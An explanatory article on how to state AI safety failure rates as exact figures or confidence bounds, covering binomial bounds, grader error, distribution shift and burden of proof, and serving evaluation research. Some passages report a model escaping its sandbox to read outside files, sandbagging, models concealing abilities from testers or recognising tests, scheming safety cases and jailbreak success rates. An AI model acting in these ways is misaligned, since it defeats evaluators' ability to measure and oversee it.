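# Stating AI failure rates as bounds or exact figures: sampling error, distribution shift and the statistics of safety claims

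## What a failure-rate claim says

In a safety test of an AI system, a tester usually sends the system a set of prompts, a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each output is a failure, and the tester counts the failures. Developers publish such results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and readers take them as evidence of how the system will behave in use. The statistics of safety claims deals with whether the count supports an exact failure rate, an upper bound or a lower bound, and for which inputs.

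Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts, the number in the public benchmark AdvBench, and the grader flags no failures. The tester could write "the failure rate is 0%", "the failure rate is at most 0.57%" or "no failures were found", which mean quite different things.

"No failures were found" describes only 520 outputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of statement descriptive and distinguish it from an inferential claim, which generalises from the observed cases to a wider population. Only a grading mistake could make the descriptive statement false, but it gives almost no information, because it would be just as true after five prompts with no failures.

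"The failure rate is 0%" is an extreme inferential claim. It means that no failure will occur in any number of further trials, which is why Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, calls it "a very strong statement". A test of 520 prompts with no failures is not enough to support it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system with a true failure rate of one in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing 520 independent trials without a failure. The same system would fail about a thousand times in a million uses.

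The claim "the failure rate is at most 0.57%", with 95% confidence, is also inferential but much weaker. If the true rate were 0.57%, or about one in 174, a run of 520 trials would produce no failures only one time in twenty. The claim is consistent with a true rate of 0.5%, 0.001% or zero. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this bound instead of saying that they observed no harmful outputs.

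### What fixes a failure rate

A failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution of inputs and run under stated settings, ends in a defined failure. It has no value until the tester has fixed five things:

- the model with its settings, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text) and the temperature, which controls how random the outputs are;
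- the distribution of inputs;
- the procedure that elicits failures, including how many attempts it makes;
- the definition of failure;
- the grader.

Kaur makes the same point with a slightly different list (model, elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol) and concludes that a harm rate depends on more than the model. Changing the inputs, the procedure, the definition or the grader will produce a different number for the same model.

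A model's failure rate can depend on its settings. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A single failure rate for "Opus 5" would have to describe one of those configurations or some mixture of them.

The test procedure can change the number much more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat were 89% for the first method and 31% for the second. But the first method generated 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the second generated only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt has a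 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests, about 20% succeeded on a single response under most settings. At high temperatures, the rate was far higher when one success among 49 responses was enough.

The word "trial" needs a definition too. It may mean a prompt, a response or a whole red-team campaign, in which an expert probes the system and adapts to its replies. Kaur points out that a hundred probes in such a campaign count as one trial, not a hundred.

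In practice, the inputs and the definition of failure are hard to separate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large jailbreaking study. Models "failed" on these prompts between 31% and 52% of the time without any jailbreak. One of the prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. If the test counts every compliant answer as a failure, much of the measured rate consists of behaviour that nobody has reason to prevent.

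Kaur includes the scoring rule among the things that determine the rate, since a stricter rule that flags borderline outputs produces a higher rate. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the grader from the criteria it applies, because people want to know how often the system violates the criteria, and the grader measures this imperfectly. This separation is more useful for judging a claim, because the count is always of outputs the grader flagged. It estimates the rate of real failures only as far as the grader applies the definition correctly.

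### The binomial model and the meaning of confidence

Going from a count to a rate requires a model of how the count came about, and the standard choice is the binomial model. It has *n* independent trials, each of which ends in failure with the same probability *p*. The number of failures *k* then varies from test to test, and the probability of getting exactly *k* is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

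When there are no failures, this reduces to $(1-p)^n$, which gives the 59% above. The tester knows *n* and *k* and wants to estimate *p*.

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) explain that, for robot tests, the statistical model requires that trials not influence one another's outcomes and that conditions not drift between trials. The model no longer applies if the tester keeps running trials until the results look good. Prompts need not all be equally dangerous. If the tester draws each prompt independently from the distribution and takes one response to each, *p* is the average failure probability over that distribution.

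That average is taken over a population of inputs, most of which the tester never runs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) separates the empirical error, measured on the test set, from the expected error on new cases from the same population. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the broader set of similar questions. The same score can estimate either, but with different uncertainty. If only those 520 prompts matter, the only uncertainty is whether the model would respond the same way on another run. Treating them as a sample adds the uncertainty that a different selection of prompts could have produced a different score.

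Confidence levels describe how a method performs over many tests. According to NIST's *What are confidence intervals?*, a 95% level means that if someone sampled the same population repeatedly and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Similarly, if many teams tested the same system with fresh samples of 520 prompts and each computed a one-sided 95% upper bound, at least 95% of the bounds would lie above the true rate in the long run. If the true rate is 0.6%, roughly 4% of the teams will see no failures and wrongly report "at most 0.57%", and they won't be able to tell from their data that they are wrong.

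The 95% describes how often the method produces bounds that cover the true rate, not the probability that the true rate lies below 0.57%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what a tester knows before seeing the data with what the tester knows afterwards. Before the test, the method has a fixed chance of covering the true rate, but once the bound is calculated, it either covers that rate or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that assigning a probability to a particular interval requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. It adds that even the long-run 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. The 95% is also not the chance that the interval will contain the next study's estimate. When two equally precise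 studies measure the same quantity under ideal conditions, the 95% interval from one contains the estimate from the other only 83% of the time.

Even trained people often misread confidence intervals as probability ranges for the true value. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) found this error to be common in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statisticians.

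A bound on a failure rate is easy to misread because it contains two probabilities. In "at most 0.57%, at 95% confidence", the 0.57% refers to failures in future operation under the same conditions, and the 95% refers to the chance of drawing a sample that gives a correct bound. Scholz notes that a tester can make the risk of a wrong bound as small as desired by raising the confidence level. Doing so raises the bound but doesn't change the failure rate.

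### The forms of claim

A test with some failures illustrates the forms of claim better than one with none. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported a test on 328 prompts, and on four of them the model's response was scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, that is 4 failures in 328. Kaur gives the two-sided interval, and the exact method used for it also gives the one-sided bounds.

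| Form | Definition | For 4 failures in 328 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | A single figure, usually failures divided by trials | 1.2% |
| Two-sided interval | A lower and an upper limit that bracket the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated tests | 0.33% to 3.09%, at 95% confidence |
| At-most claim | The rate does not exceed a stated value, at a stated confidence level | At most 2.8%, at 95% confidence |
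| At-least claim | The rate is no lower than a stated value, at a stated confidence level | At least 0.42%, at 95% confidence |

The at-most figure is lower than the top of the two-sided interval because the one-sided calculation puts the whole 5% allowance for error on one side. If a test finds no failures, the lower bound is zero, so the at-least claim is true whatever the failure rate is.

All four rows concern prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. Kaur observes that the published numbers are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences.

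A lower bound on a success rate is an upper bound on the failure rate, and vice versa. For example, Vincent and colleagues compute lower bounds on how often a robot completes its task, and "at least 90% success" means "at most 10% failure". Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025) also reports successes. It gives the rate of harmless responses to requests that violate Anthropic's policies as 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. The failure rate is therefore estimated at 1.24%, with a range from 0.95% to 1.53%.

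Some published sentences resemble these forms but are only descriptions. Anthropic wrote of its model Mythos 5.1 that certain unwanted actions occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", and that monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. As worded, the first statement describes the share of already monitored completions that were flagged, although it looks like an at-most claim. The statement about sandbagging is also a description. Either could become an at-most claim about future completions if Anthropic added the number of trials, a confidence level and the population it had in mind.

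An existence claim ("it can happen") needs no rate. Anthropic reported that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. One confirmed case shows that the model can do this, but gives little evidence of how often it does, particularly when the tester was looking for failures and didn't count attempts. A test that finds no failures may bound how often its procedure elicits the behaviour, but Kaur argues that it gives almost no evidence about whether another procedure could.

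A comparison ("less often than the last model") doesn't give either model's failure rate. Anthropic stated that Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a test on election integrity. That could be true whether both models fail rarely or often. Vincent and colleagues make this objection to the standard tests for comparing two systems, which can show which one is better without showing how often either succeeds.

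### Three sources of error

The tester's figure can differ from the rate that matters because of chance in the sample, measurement errors, or a difference between the test and deployment. Confidence levels account only for chance. Running more trials also automatically reduces only the error from chance. For example, Kaur's upper bound after a test with no failures falls from 0.57% at 520 trials to 0.14% at 2,100.

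Measurement error does not behave like this. Let sensitivity be the share of true failures that the grader flags and specificity the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Then, on average,

$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p),$$

and *n* appears nowhere in the formula. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail exactly half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it flags 60% of the outputs from one and 46% from the other. A million more trials would only pin down 60% and 46% more precisely.

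The remaining error comes from the source of the inputs. The test distribution is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, that the tester runs the system on, and the deployment distribution is the set it receives in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, or in how the system behaves on the same input in each. The Claude Opus 4.1 figures above come from single requests in English, but users also write in other languages and have long conversations. Testing more single English requests would narrow the range around 1.24% but would not measure how often the system fails in those other cases. Kaur shows that even a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the tester assumes some link between the two distributions.

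## Choosing between an exact rate, an upper bound and a lower bound

The same test can yield an exact rate, an upper bound or a lower bound, and which to report depends mostly on what the reader has to decide. People usually argue for bounds when the decision is whether to release a system, and for exact rates when the aim is to estimate costs, track trends or rank systems.

### Arguments for one-sided claims

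Suppose a company will release a model only if its failure rate is below a threshold of 1%. It would release the model whether the true rate was 0.2% or 0.4%, so it can decide from an upper bound below 1% without knowing the exact rate.

The threshold depends on what each use is worth and what each failure costs. If each use of a product is worth one cent and each failure costs ten dollars, the product is worth running as long as fewer than 0.1% of uses fail. Kaur applies similar reasoning to the odds that a model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model would be *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when those odds are no higher than 1 to *L*. A regulator who sets *L* at 100 and starts from even odds would need a test result that lowers those odds by a factor of 100.

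Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, used an upper bound to decide whether a procedure for finding faults in a simulated system reported faults in healthy components too often. Before the formal run, they set a tolerance of 20%. The procedure made no false reports on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, so it passed. They add that the procedure may still make false reports, and that the result doesn't cover kinds of component missing from the test. The exact estimate of 0% would have led to the same decision, but it wouldn't have shown how uncertain a rate measured on 20 components is.

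The threshold argument is weaker when there are more than two options. A company may be able to release the model to a few customers first or add a filter, and whether that is worth the expense depends on how far the rate is from 1%. Readers also have different thresholds. A published upper bound of 0.57% helps anyone with a higher threshold, including a hospital that needs 0.7%. The hospital couldn't tell from "passed the 1% test" whether the model met its threshold.

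A claim stated as a bound can also hold despite some grading mistakes. After 520 prompts with no recorded failures, the upper bound is 0.57%, which supports a claim of "at most 1%". If the grader missed one failure, the correct bound would be 0.91%, and the data would still support the claim. If it missed two, the bound would be 1.21%, and the data would no longer support it. A claim of exactly 0% would be wrong after a single missed failure.

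That comparison is a little unfair to exact rates. Someone who reports 1.2% rarely means to exclude 1.3%, and an interval next to the figure shows how rough it is. The argument therefore applies mainly to figures without an interval. The margin also protects only against errors that the tester can show are smaller than the margin. A tester can check a grader against human judgments, but nothing limits in advance how far deployment may differ from the test.

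When the tester knows the direction of an error but not its size, the exact rate is off, but one of the two bounds still holds. The 4 flagged failures in 328 prompts from the Claude 2 model card gave a lower bound of 0.42% and an upper bound of 2.8%. If the grader overlooks some failures but never flags a harmless output, the true rate is higher than the flagged rate, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may be too low. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the upper bound should be about 5.5%. Prompts that are more provocative than ordinary use raise the measured rate, so the upper bound still holds for ordinary use but the lower bound may be too high.

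It can be hard to know whether a measured failure rate is too high or too low, and when it could be either, neither an upper nor a lower bound is safe to report. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. A benchmark may underestimate an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) if, for example, the agent fails because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, which has nothing to do with the ability under test.

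The case for bounds is strongest after a test with no failures. Dividing failures by trials then gives zero, and hardly anyone believes that a language model will never fail. Another way to get an exact figure is to start by assuming how likely each failure rate is, but without any failures, the result depends heavily on that assumption. If all rates seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 520 trials with no failures is 1 in 522, or 0.19%. Another common assumption, which gives more weight to rates close to 0% and 100%, produces about half that. The upper bound has the advantage of not needing such an assumption.

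### Arguments for exact rates

Anyone who has to pay for failures needs to know the failure rate, because the expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses. An upper bound of 0.57% implies only that the expected number over a million uses is at most 5,700, which is not much help in setting a budget.

Upper bounds are also awkward to add. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts in each of ten categories of harm and finds no failures, and the product gets 100,000 uses in each category. The upper bound for each category is about 570 expected failures, and adding the ten bounds gives 5,700. But if every failure rate were that high, all ten tests would be very unlikely to find no failures. The 5,200 clean trials together support an upper bound of about 580 failures across all ten categories, so adding the separate bounds overstates the total roughly tenfold. Expected values can be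 added, because the expected total is their sum.

Even an exact failure rate isn't enough to calculate expected harm, which also depends on how bad each failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass/fail rates and ignore severity. It also points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

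Forecasts need best guesses too. If the upper bound falls from one model to the next, the models may have become safer or the tests may have become larger. Lower bounds have a similar problem, which Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analyse with a mathematical model. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and let $r(u)$ stand for the sensitivity of the available tests at level $u$. The estimate $\hat{y}$ is the highest level at which some test detects a capability. If the system's true level is $y_t$, the probability that the estimate is no higher than $x$ is

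$$P(\hat{y} \le x) = \exp\left(-\int_x^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If the tests have the same sensitivity *k* at every level, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/*k* on average, a roughly constant gap that leaves the trend intact. But if the higher levels lack good tests, the estimate stops rising while the system becomes more dangerous, and testers notice late that it has crossed a threshold. The model is theoretical, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to fill in with real numbers. Still, it shows why readers need to know how the tests changed before treating a series of lower bounds as a trend.

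Bounds also depend on how much a system was tested, as well as how safe it is. Ten trials with no failures give an upper bound of 26%, because a system that fails 26% of the time would pass all ten about one time in twenty. Ranking by upper bound therefore favours a system with 4 failures in 328 trials, whose bound is 2.8%, over one with no failures in ten. Ranking by exact rate reverses the order, with 1.2% for the first system and 0% for the second, but this isn't much better, because a system with a true failure rate of 1.2% would pass all ten trials 89% of the time.

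To rank two systems, a tester has to estimate the difference between their failure rates under the same procedure, which takes far more data than bounding one system's rate. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

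Another objection is that a company can choose a threshold after seeing the result. If it sees a bound of 0.57% and then announces a threshold of 0.6%, the pass means very little, because the model was never at risk of failing. The bound is still valid, since its calculation doesn't involve the threshold.

Choosing how to count after seeing the data does more damage. Counting each component separately under each of the simulation's operating conditions would have given Zhu and Chang 54 cases instead of 20 and lowered their upper bound from 13.9% to 5.4%. They had chosen the component as the unit beforehand, and they report the 5.4% only as a description. Exact rates need no threshold, but a convenient choice of what to count can distort them too.

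### Publishing the counts, the estimate and the bound

The usual answer is that testers should publish the counts, the estimate and the bound together. Kaur's reporting template includes the number of failures, the number and definition of trials, the upper bound and the strongest claim that the design supports. Developers already have most of these figures, and publishing them would let readers calculate whichever one they need. However, in nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

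Even if a report gives the count, the estimate and both bounds, someone still has to decide whether to release the model when the figures fall on different sides of the threshold. With 4 failures in 328 trials and a threshold of 1%, for example, the estimate is slightly above the threshold, the lower bound is below it and the upper bound is well above it. Reporting every figure also doesn't correct errors that affect them all. If the grader misses half of the failures, the count, the estimate and both bounds are too low.

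*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's safety case that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. Two reviewers tried to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence supported the claim. The review team left these point estimates out of its main findings because they were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped, and used categories such as "moderate confirmation" instead. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to deployment, and more precise estimates would not have resolved either.

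### Whether tests can give upper bounds at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests of dangerous capabilities can only give lower bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much. If it doesn't complete the task, better prompting, more training or better tools might still bring the ability out, and testers have no principled way to know when they have tried hard enough. In a safety test, a model that completes a dangerous task has "failed", so a lower bound on the capability is also a lower bound on the failure rate.

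GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a kind of memory error in software) in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Sampling error explains little of this increase. An upper bound on the success rate from the first test could have been correct for that setup but useless for predicting the results of the second.

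Upper bounds are even harder to defend if the model may be hiding something. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes the tester and the model by the distinctions each can draw between inputs. A model that draws all of the tester's distinctions and some finer ones can answer as if it drew only the tester's. But if it misses one of the tester's distinctions, it has to give the same answer to two inputs the tester sees as different, and a thorough test will catch it. Passing therefore shows that the model is at least as discerning as the tester, but puts no upper limit on what it can distinguish. Pressing the model harder doesn't help, although a more discerning tester might.

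Mahran concludes that claiming from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability requires assuming the model cooperated with the test. The proof shows only that concealment is possible in principle. It assumes the model knows how the tester perceives its answers and can work out the right imitation, which a real model may be unable to do.

These arguments concern what a model can do under any setup anyone might try, and nobody can sample from all the future ways of using a model. A failure rate is narrower because it applies to one procedure and one distribution of inputs. Barnett and Thiergart's argument doesn't rule out bounding how often a model gives wrong dosages to ordinary users, since a tester can sample those users' requests.

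Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception for misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what attackers could get a model to do, rather than everything it can do. Testers might manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. That advantage shrinks or disappears if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also think that current tests fall short even for misuse. They don't extend the exception to a misaligned model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

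*When does capability elicitation bound risk* proposes a method of this kind, in which the developer replaces the people and models it doesn't trust with "bounding adversaries", testers who are at least as dangerous as whoever they stand in for. If the testers can't cause harm, the real users presumably can't either. This is hard to do for a model with public weights, because no test team can match the whole research community. The paper suggests forecasting improvements in elicitation and repeating the tests as conditions change.

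How well this works depends on how much elicitation tends to improve. In the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant gives up on strict guarantees but thinks probabilistic bounds are achievable, such as a 95% upper limit on what a determined group could get a model to do in four years' time by spending a million dollars on improving it.

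Another participant says that better scaffolding may bring diminishing returns and rarely double the performance of a well-tested model. Alternatively, a new method may sometimes make a model ten times better, which would leave very wide error bars on the performance of the best undiscovered method. The participant is optimistic that the first possibility is closer to the truth but says that nobody knows. The jump from 5% to 71% looks more like the second, although it comes from one older model on one benchmark.

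A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests a rough way to bound the gap. Training models by trial and error on certain kinds of task probably brings out most of what they can do on those tasks. A cautious tester could assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do equally well on messier tasks, but the resulting bound would be only as reliable as that assumption.

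People also disagree about whether tests should aim at upper bounds. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in *We need a science of evals* that high-stakes decisions require much more rigorous tests, and noted that tests often aim to estimate an upper bound on capabilities. One commenter objected that "there is no setup in which the model does this" is very hard to show, while it is much easier to show one setup in which the model did something dangerous, and a frightening demonstration may be enough to make policymakers act. The commenter added that aeroplanes are safe because they are designed for known conditions and flown only in those conditions.

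The authors replied that people will treat a lack of bad results as evidence of safety whatever caveats the tester adds, especially when a release depends on passing. They also thought aviation does use upper bounds, and gave the example of a wing material that breaks on average once in ten million flight miles within a certain temperature range. The commenter answered that this works because nobody takes the wing outside that range, and suggested keeping AI systems out of situations where nobody can guarantee their behaviour.

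The two sides disagree less than they seem to. With a confidence level added, the statement about the wing would be an upper bound for stated conditions, like a bound of 0.57% for a certain kind of prompt. In both cases, someone has to keep the system within those conditions. The commenter conceded that this is harder for a language model. A few measurements describe most of what matters about the air around a wing, but people use language models in situations that vary in a great many ways.

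Lower bounds need assumptions too. A look-up table with a stored answer for each test question would get every question right and be unable to answer any others, so a positive result shows an ability beyond the test questions only if one assumes that the system isn't like this. Negative results need a similar assumption, because a system could recognise test questions and send them to a harmless component while a dangerous component handles everything else.

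A look-up table and a system that recognises tests are both unrealistic, but the look-up table is much easier to rule out, because the tester only has to write new questions after training has finished. New questions don't expose a system that recognises tests, since they may look like a test too. Lower bounds are therefore better supported than upper bounds, though mainly for similar tasks, a reservation Barnett and Thiergart also make. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but its score is weaker evidence about real tasks, which don't come from a standard set.

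A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Kaur asks how far each result, in a test of 520 prompts, should shift the odds between some failure rate and half that rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favours the higher one by 1.5 to 1. If they are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure then also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

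### Who has to prove what

A developer who claims that a model is safe enough needs an upper bound on its failure rate that is below the threshold, while a critic who claims that it is too dangerous needs a lower bound above the threshold. With 4 failures in 328 trials and a threshold of 1%, the threshold lies between the two bounds, so the data support neither claim. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof.

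Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Such arguments often leave out important risks, and the people assessing them may not notice. The paper therefore recommends that outside experts present a "risk case", so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial.

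Putting the burden of proof on the developer also encourages testing. A developer who runs ten trials without a failure can claim only that the failure rate is "at most 26%", and must run more trials to claim a smaller figure. If critics had to prove danger, the developer would have little reason to run more, because a test with no failures gives a lower bound of zero. But putting the burden on the developer doesn't encourage better trials, since easy prompts and weak attacks reduce the upper bound just as a safer model would. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes a related argument that the developer can't be the only assessor, because outsiders with better tools or more computing power may get more out of the model.

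Developers often don't meet this burden. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a one-sided test of whether its rate is below a stated threshold. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability lacked the statistical power to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say how it had reached this conclusion or what results would change its mind.

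Critics face a similar problem, because they cannot calculate a failure rate without counting how many trials they ran. One failure in 520 randomly drawn trials gives a lower bound of about 0.01% on the failure rate. This is too low to show that the rate is unacceptable for most everyday failures, but it may be enough for a catastrophic failure, where the acceptable rate may be lower still.

### Matching the form to the decision

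| Decision | Form that serves it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Release | At-most claim below a threshold set before the test | The bound covers only the tested procedure and inputs |
| Recall | At-least claim above the threshold; for catastrophic harm, one confirmed case may be enough | A failure from an uncounted search gives no rate |
| Comparison of two systems | Estimate of the difference, with an interval | Both systems need the same inputs, procedure and grader |
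| Forecast | Series of point estimates with intervals | A change in the tests can look like a change in the models |
| Insurance or cost estimate | Point estimate multiplied by uses and cost per failure, with an upper bound for reserves | Adding separate upper bounds overstates the total |

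## Computing a bound from the counts

Upper bounds, lower bounds and tests against a threshold all use the same two counts, the number of trials *n* and the number of failures *k*. Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them.

### The exact bounds

To compute an upper bound, the tester tries out possible failure rates and discards those that would make a count as low as the observed one too unlikely. The Claude 2 model card reports 4 failures in 328 prompts. If the true rate were 2%, four or fewer failures would occur in 21% of such tests, so the tester can't rule out 2%. At a true rate of 3%, that chance falls to 3%. The 95% upper bound is 2.77%, the rate at which the chance is 5%. Higher rates are ruled out because they make four or fewer failures even less likely.

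In general, the tester first chooses α, the accepted risk of a wrong bound, which is 5% for 95% confidence. The upper bound $p_U$ is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability α:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

As the rate rises from 0 to 100%, the sum on the left falls steadily from 1 to 0, so only one rate solves the equation. (If every trial failed, the upper bound is 100%.) The lower bound $p_L$ is the rate at which *k* or more failures would have probability α:

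$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

For 4 failures in 328 trials, this gives a lower bound of 0.42%. With no failures, the sum is 1 whatever the failure rate, so no rate solves the equation and the lower bound is zero.

Nobody has to search for these rates by hand. Scholz derives both bounds from the beta distribution, a family of probability distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. If $B(q;a,b)$ is the value below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies, then

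$$p_U=B(1-\alpha;\;k+1,\;n-k),\qquad p_L=B(\alpha;\;k,\;n-k+1).$$

The upper bound is BETAINV(0.95, k+1, n−k) in Excel and qbeta(0.95, k+1, n−k) in the statistics program R. Scholz gives two examples for checking a calculation: 12 failures in 1,600 trials give a 95% upper bound of 1.212%, and 4 in 500 give a lower bound of 0.274%.

The exact upper bound is correct in at least 95% of repeated tests, and often in more. With 520 trials the smallest possible upper bound is 0.57%, so the bound is always correct if the true rate is below that. At certain higher rates the share of correct bounds drops to exactly 95%, and between those rates it is higher. Scholz regards the excess over 95% as a bonus when the failures are rare accidents.

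Vincent and colleagues, who test robots and can run few trials, use a method that gives tighter bounds. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before computing the bound. The coverage is then exactly 95%, and no other method with the same guarantee gives bounds closer to the true rate on average. But two testers with identical data will report different bounds. After 520 trials without a failure, half of testers would report an upper bound below 0.44%, and one in twenty would report 0%. Such results are hard to defend in a safety claim, even though the method as a whole is valid.

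### Tests with no failures and the rule of three

When *k* is zero, the sum for the upper bound has only one term, and the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=\alpha$. The solution is

$$p_U = 1-\alpha^{1/n},$$

which gives 0.574% for 520 trials. To get an approximation that needs no calculator, take logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small rates the logarithm of $1-p_U$ is close to $-p_U$, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For 520 trials that is 0.577%.

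This is the rule of three. It always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact calculation, and Scholz suggests using it from about 100 trials. At ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known among doctors in 1983 with their paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their operations. The rule was already discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and nobody knows where it came from, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. Regulators now expect drug companies to use it for side effects that didn't occur in trials.

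The same review notes that the rule also works for subgroups, with the size of the subgroup as *n*. If 52 of the 520 prompts concern one category of harm and none of them produces a failure, the result supports only "at most 5.6%" for that category. The review mentions as a drawback that the rule can make an effect nobody has seen look more common than it is, which happens when people read the upper bound as an estimate.

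Some testers who want a small non-zero figure instead of a bound assume that the next trial would have failed. After 520 trials without a failure, they would report 1/521, or 0.19%. Scholz calculates that this figure, 1/(*n*+1), is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence.

### Bounds as tests against a threshold

Suppose the threshold is 1% and the tester wants to reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more. The tester usually calculates the probability of seeing so few failures if the rate were exactly 1%, and rejects the hypothesis if that probability is at most 5%. With no failures in 520 trials, the probability is $0.99^{520}$, or 0.5%, so the tester rejects the hypothesis. The upper bound of 0.57% leads to the same conclusion because it is below 1%.

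The two procedures always agree. The 95% upper bound is below the threshold exactly when a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects every rate at or above the threshold. This is because the probability of *k* or fewer failures falls as the rate rises, and equals 5% at the upper bound. If the threshold is above the bound, the probability is below 5% at the threshold and at every higher rate, so the test rejects them all. If the threshold is below the bound, as 0.5% is here, the probability at the threshold is above 5% (it is 7.4%), and the test does not reject it. Similarly, a lower bound above the threshold means that a test rejects every rate at or below the threshold.

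*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test for control software on this rule. The buyer can run the software but can't look inside it. An episode counts as a failure if the software exceeds its safety budget or misses its goal. Missing the goal counts because software that stopped at once would never break a safety rule. The buyer accepts the software only if the exact upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the threshold. Each episode begins from a fresh random state to keep the trials independent.

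### One-sided and two-sided levels

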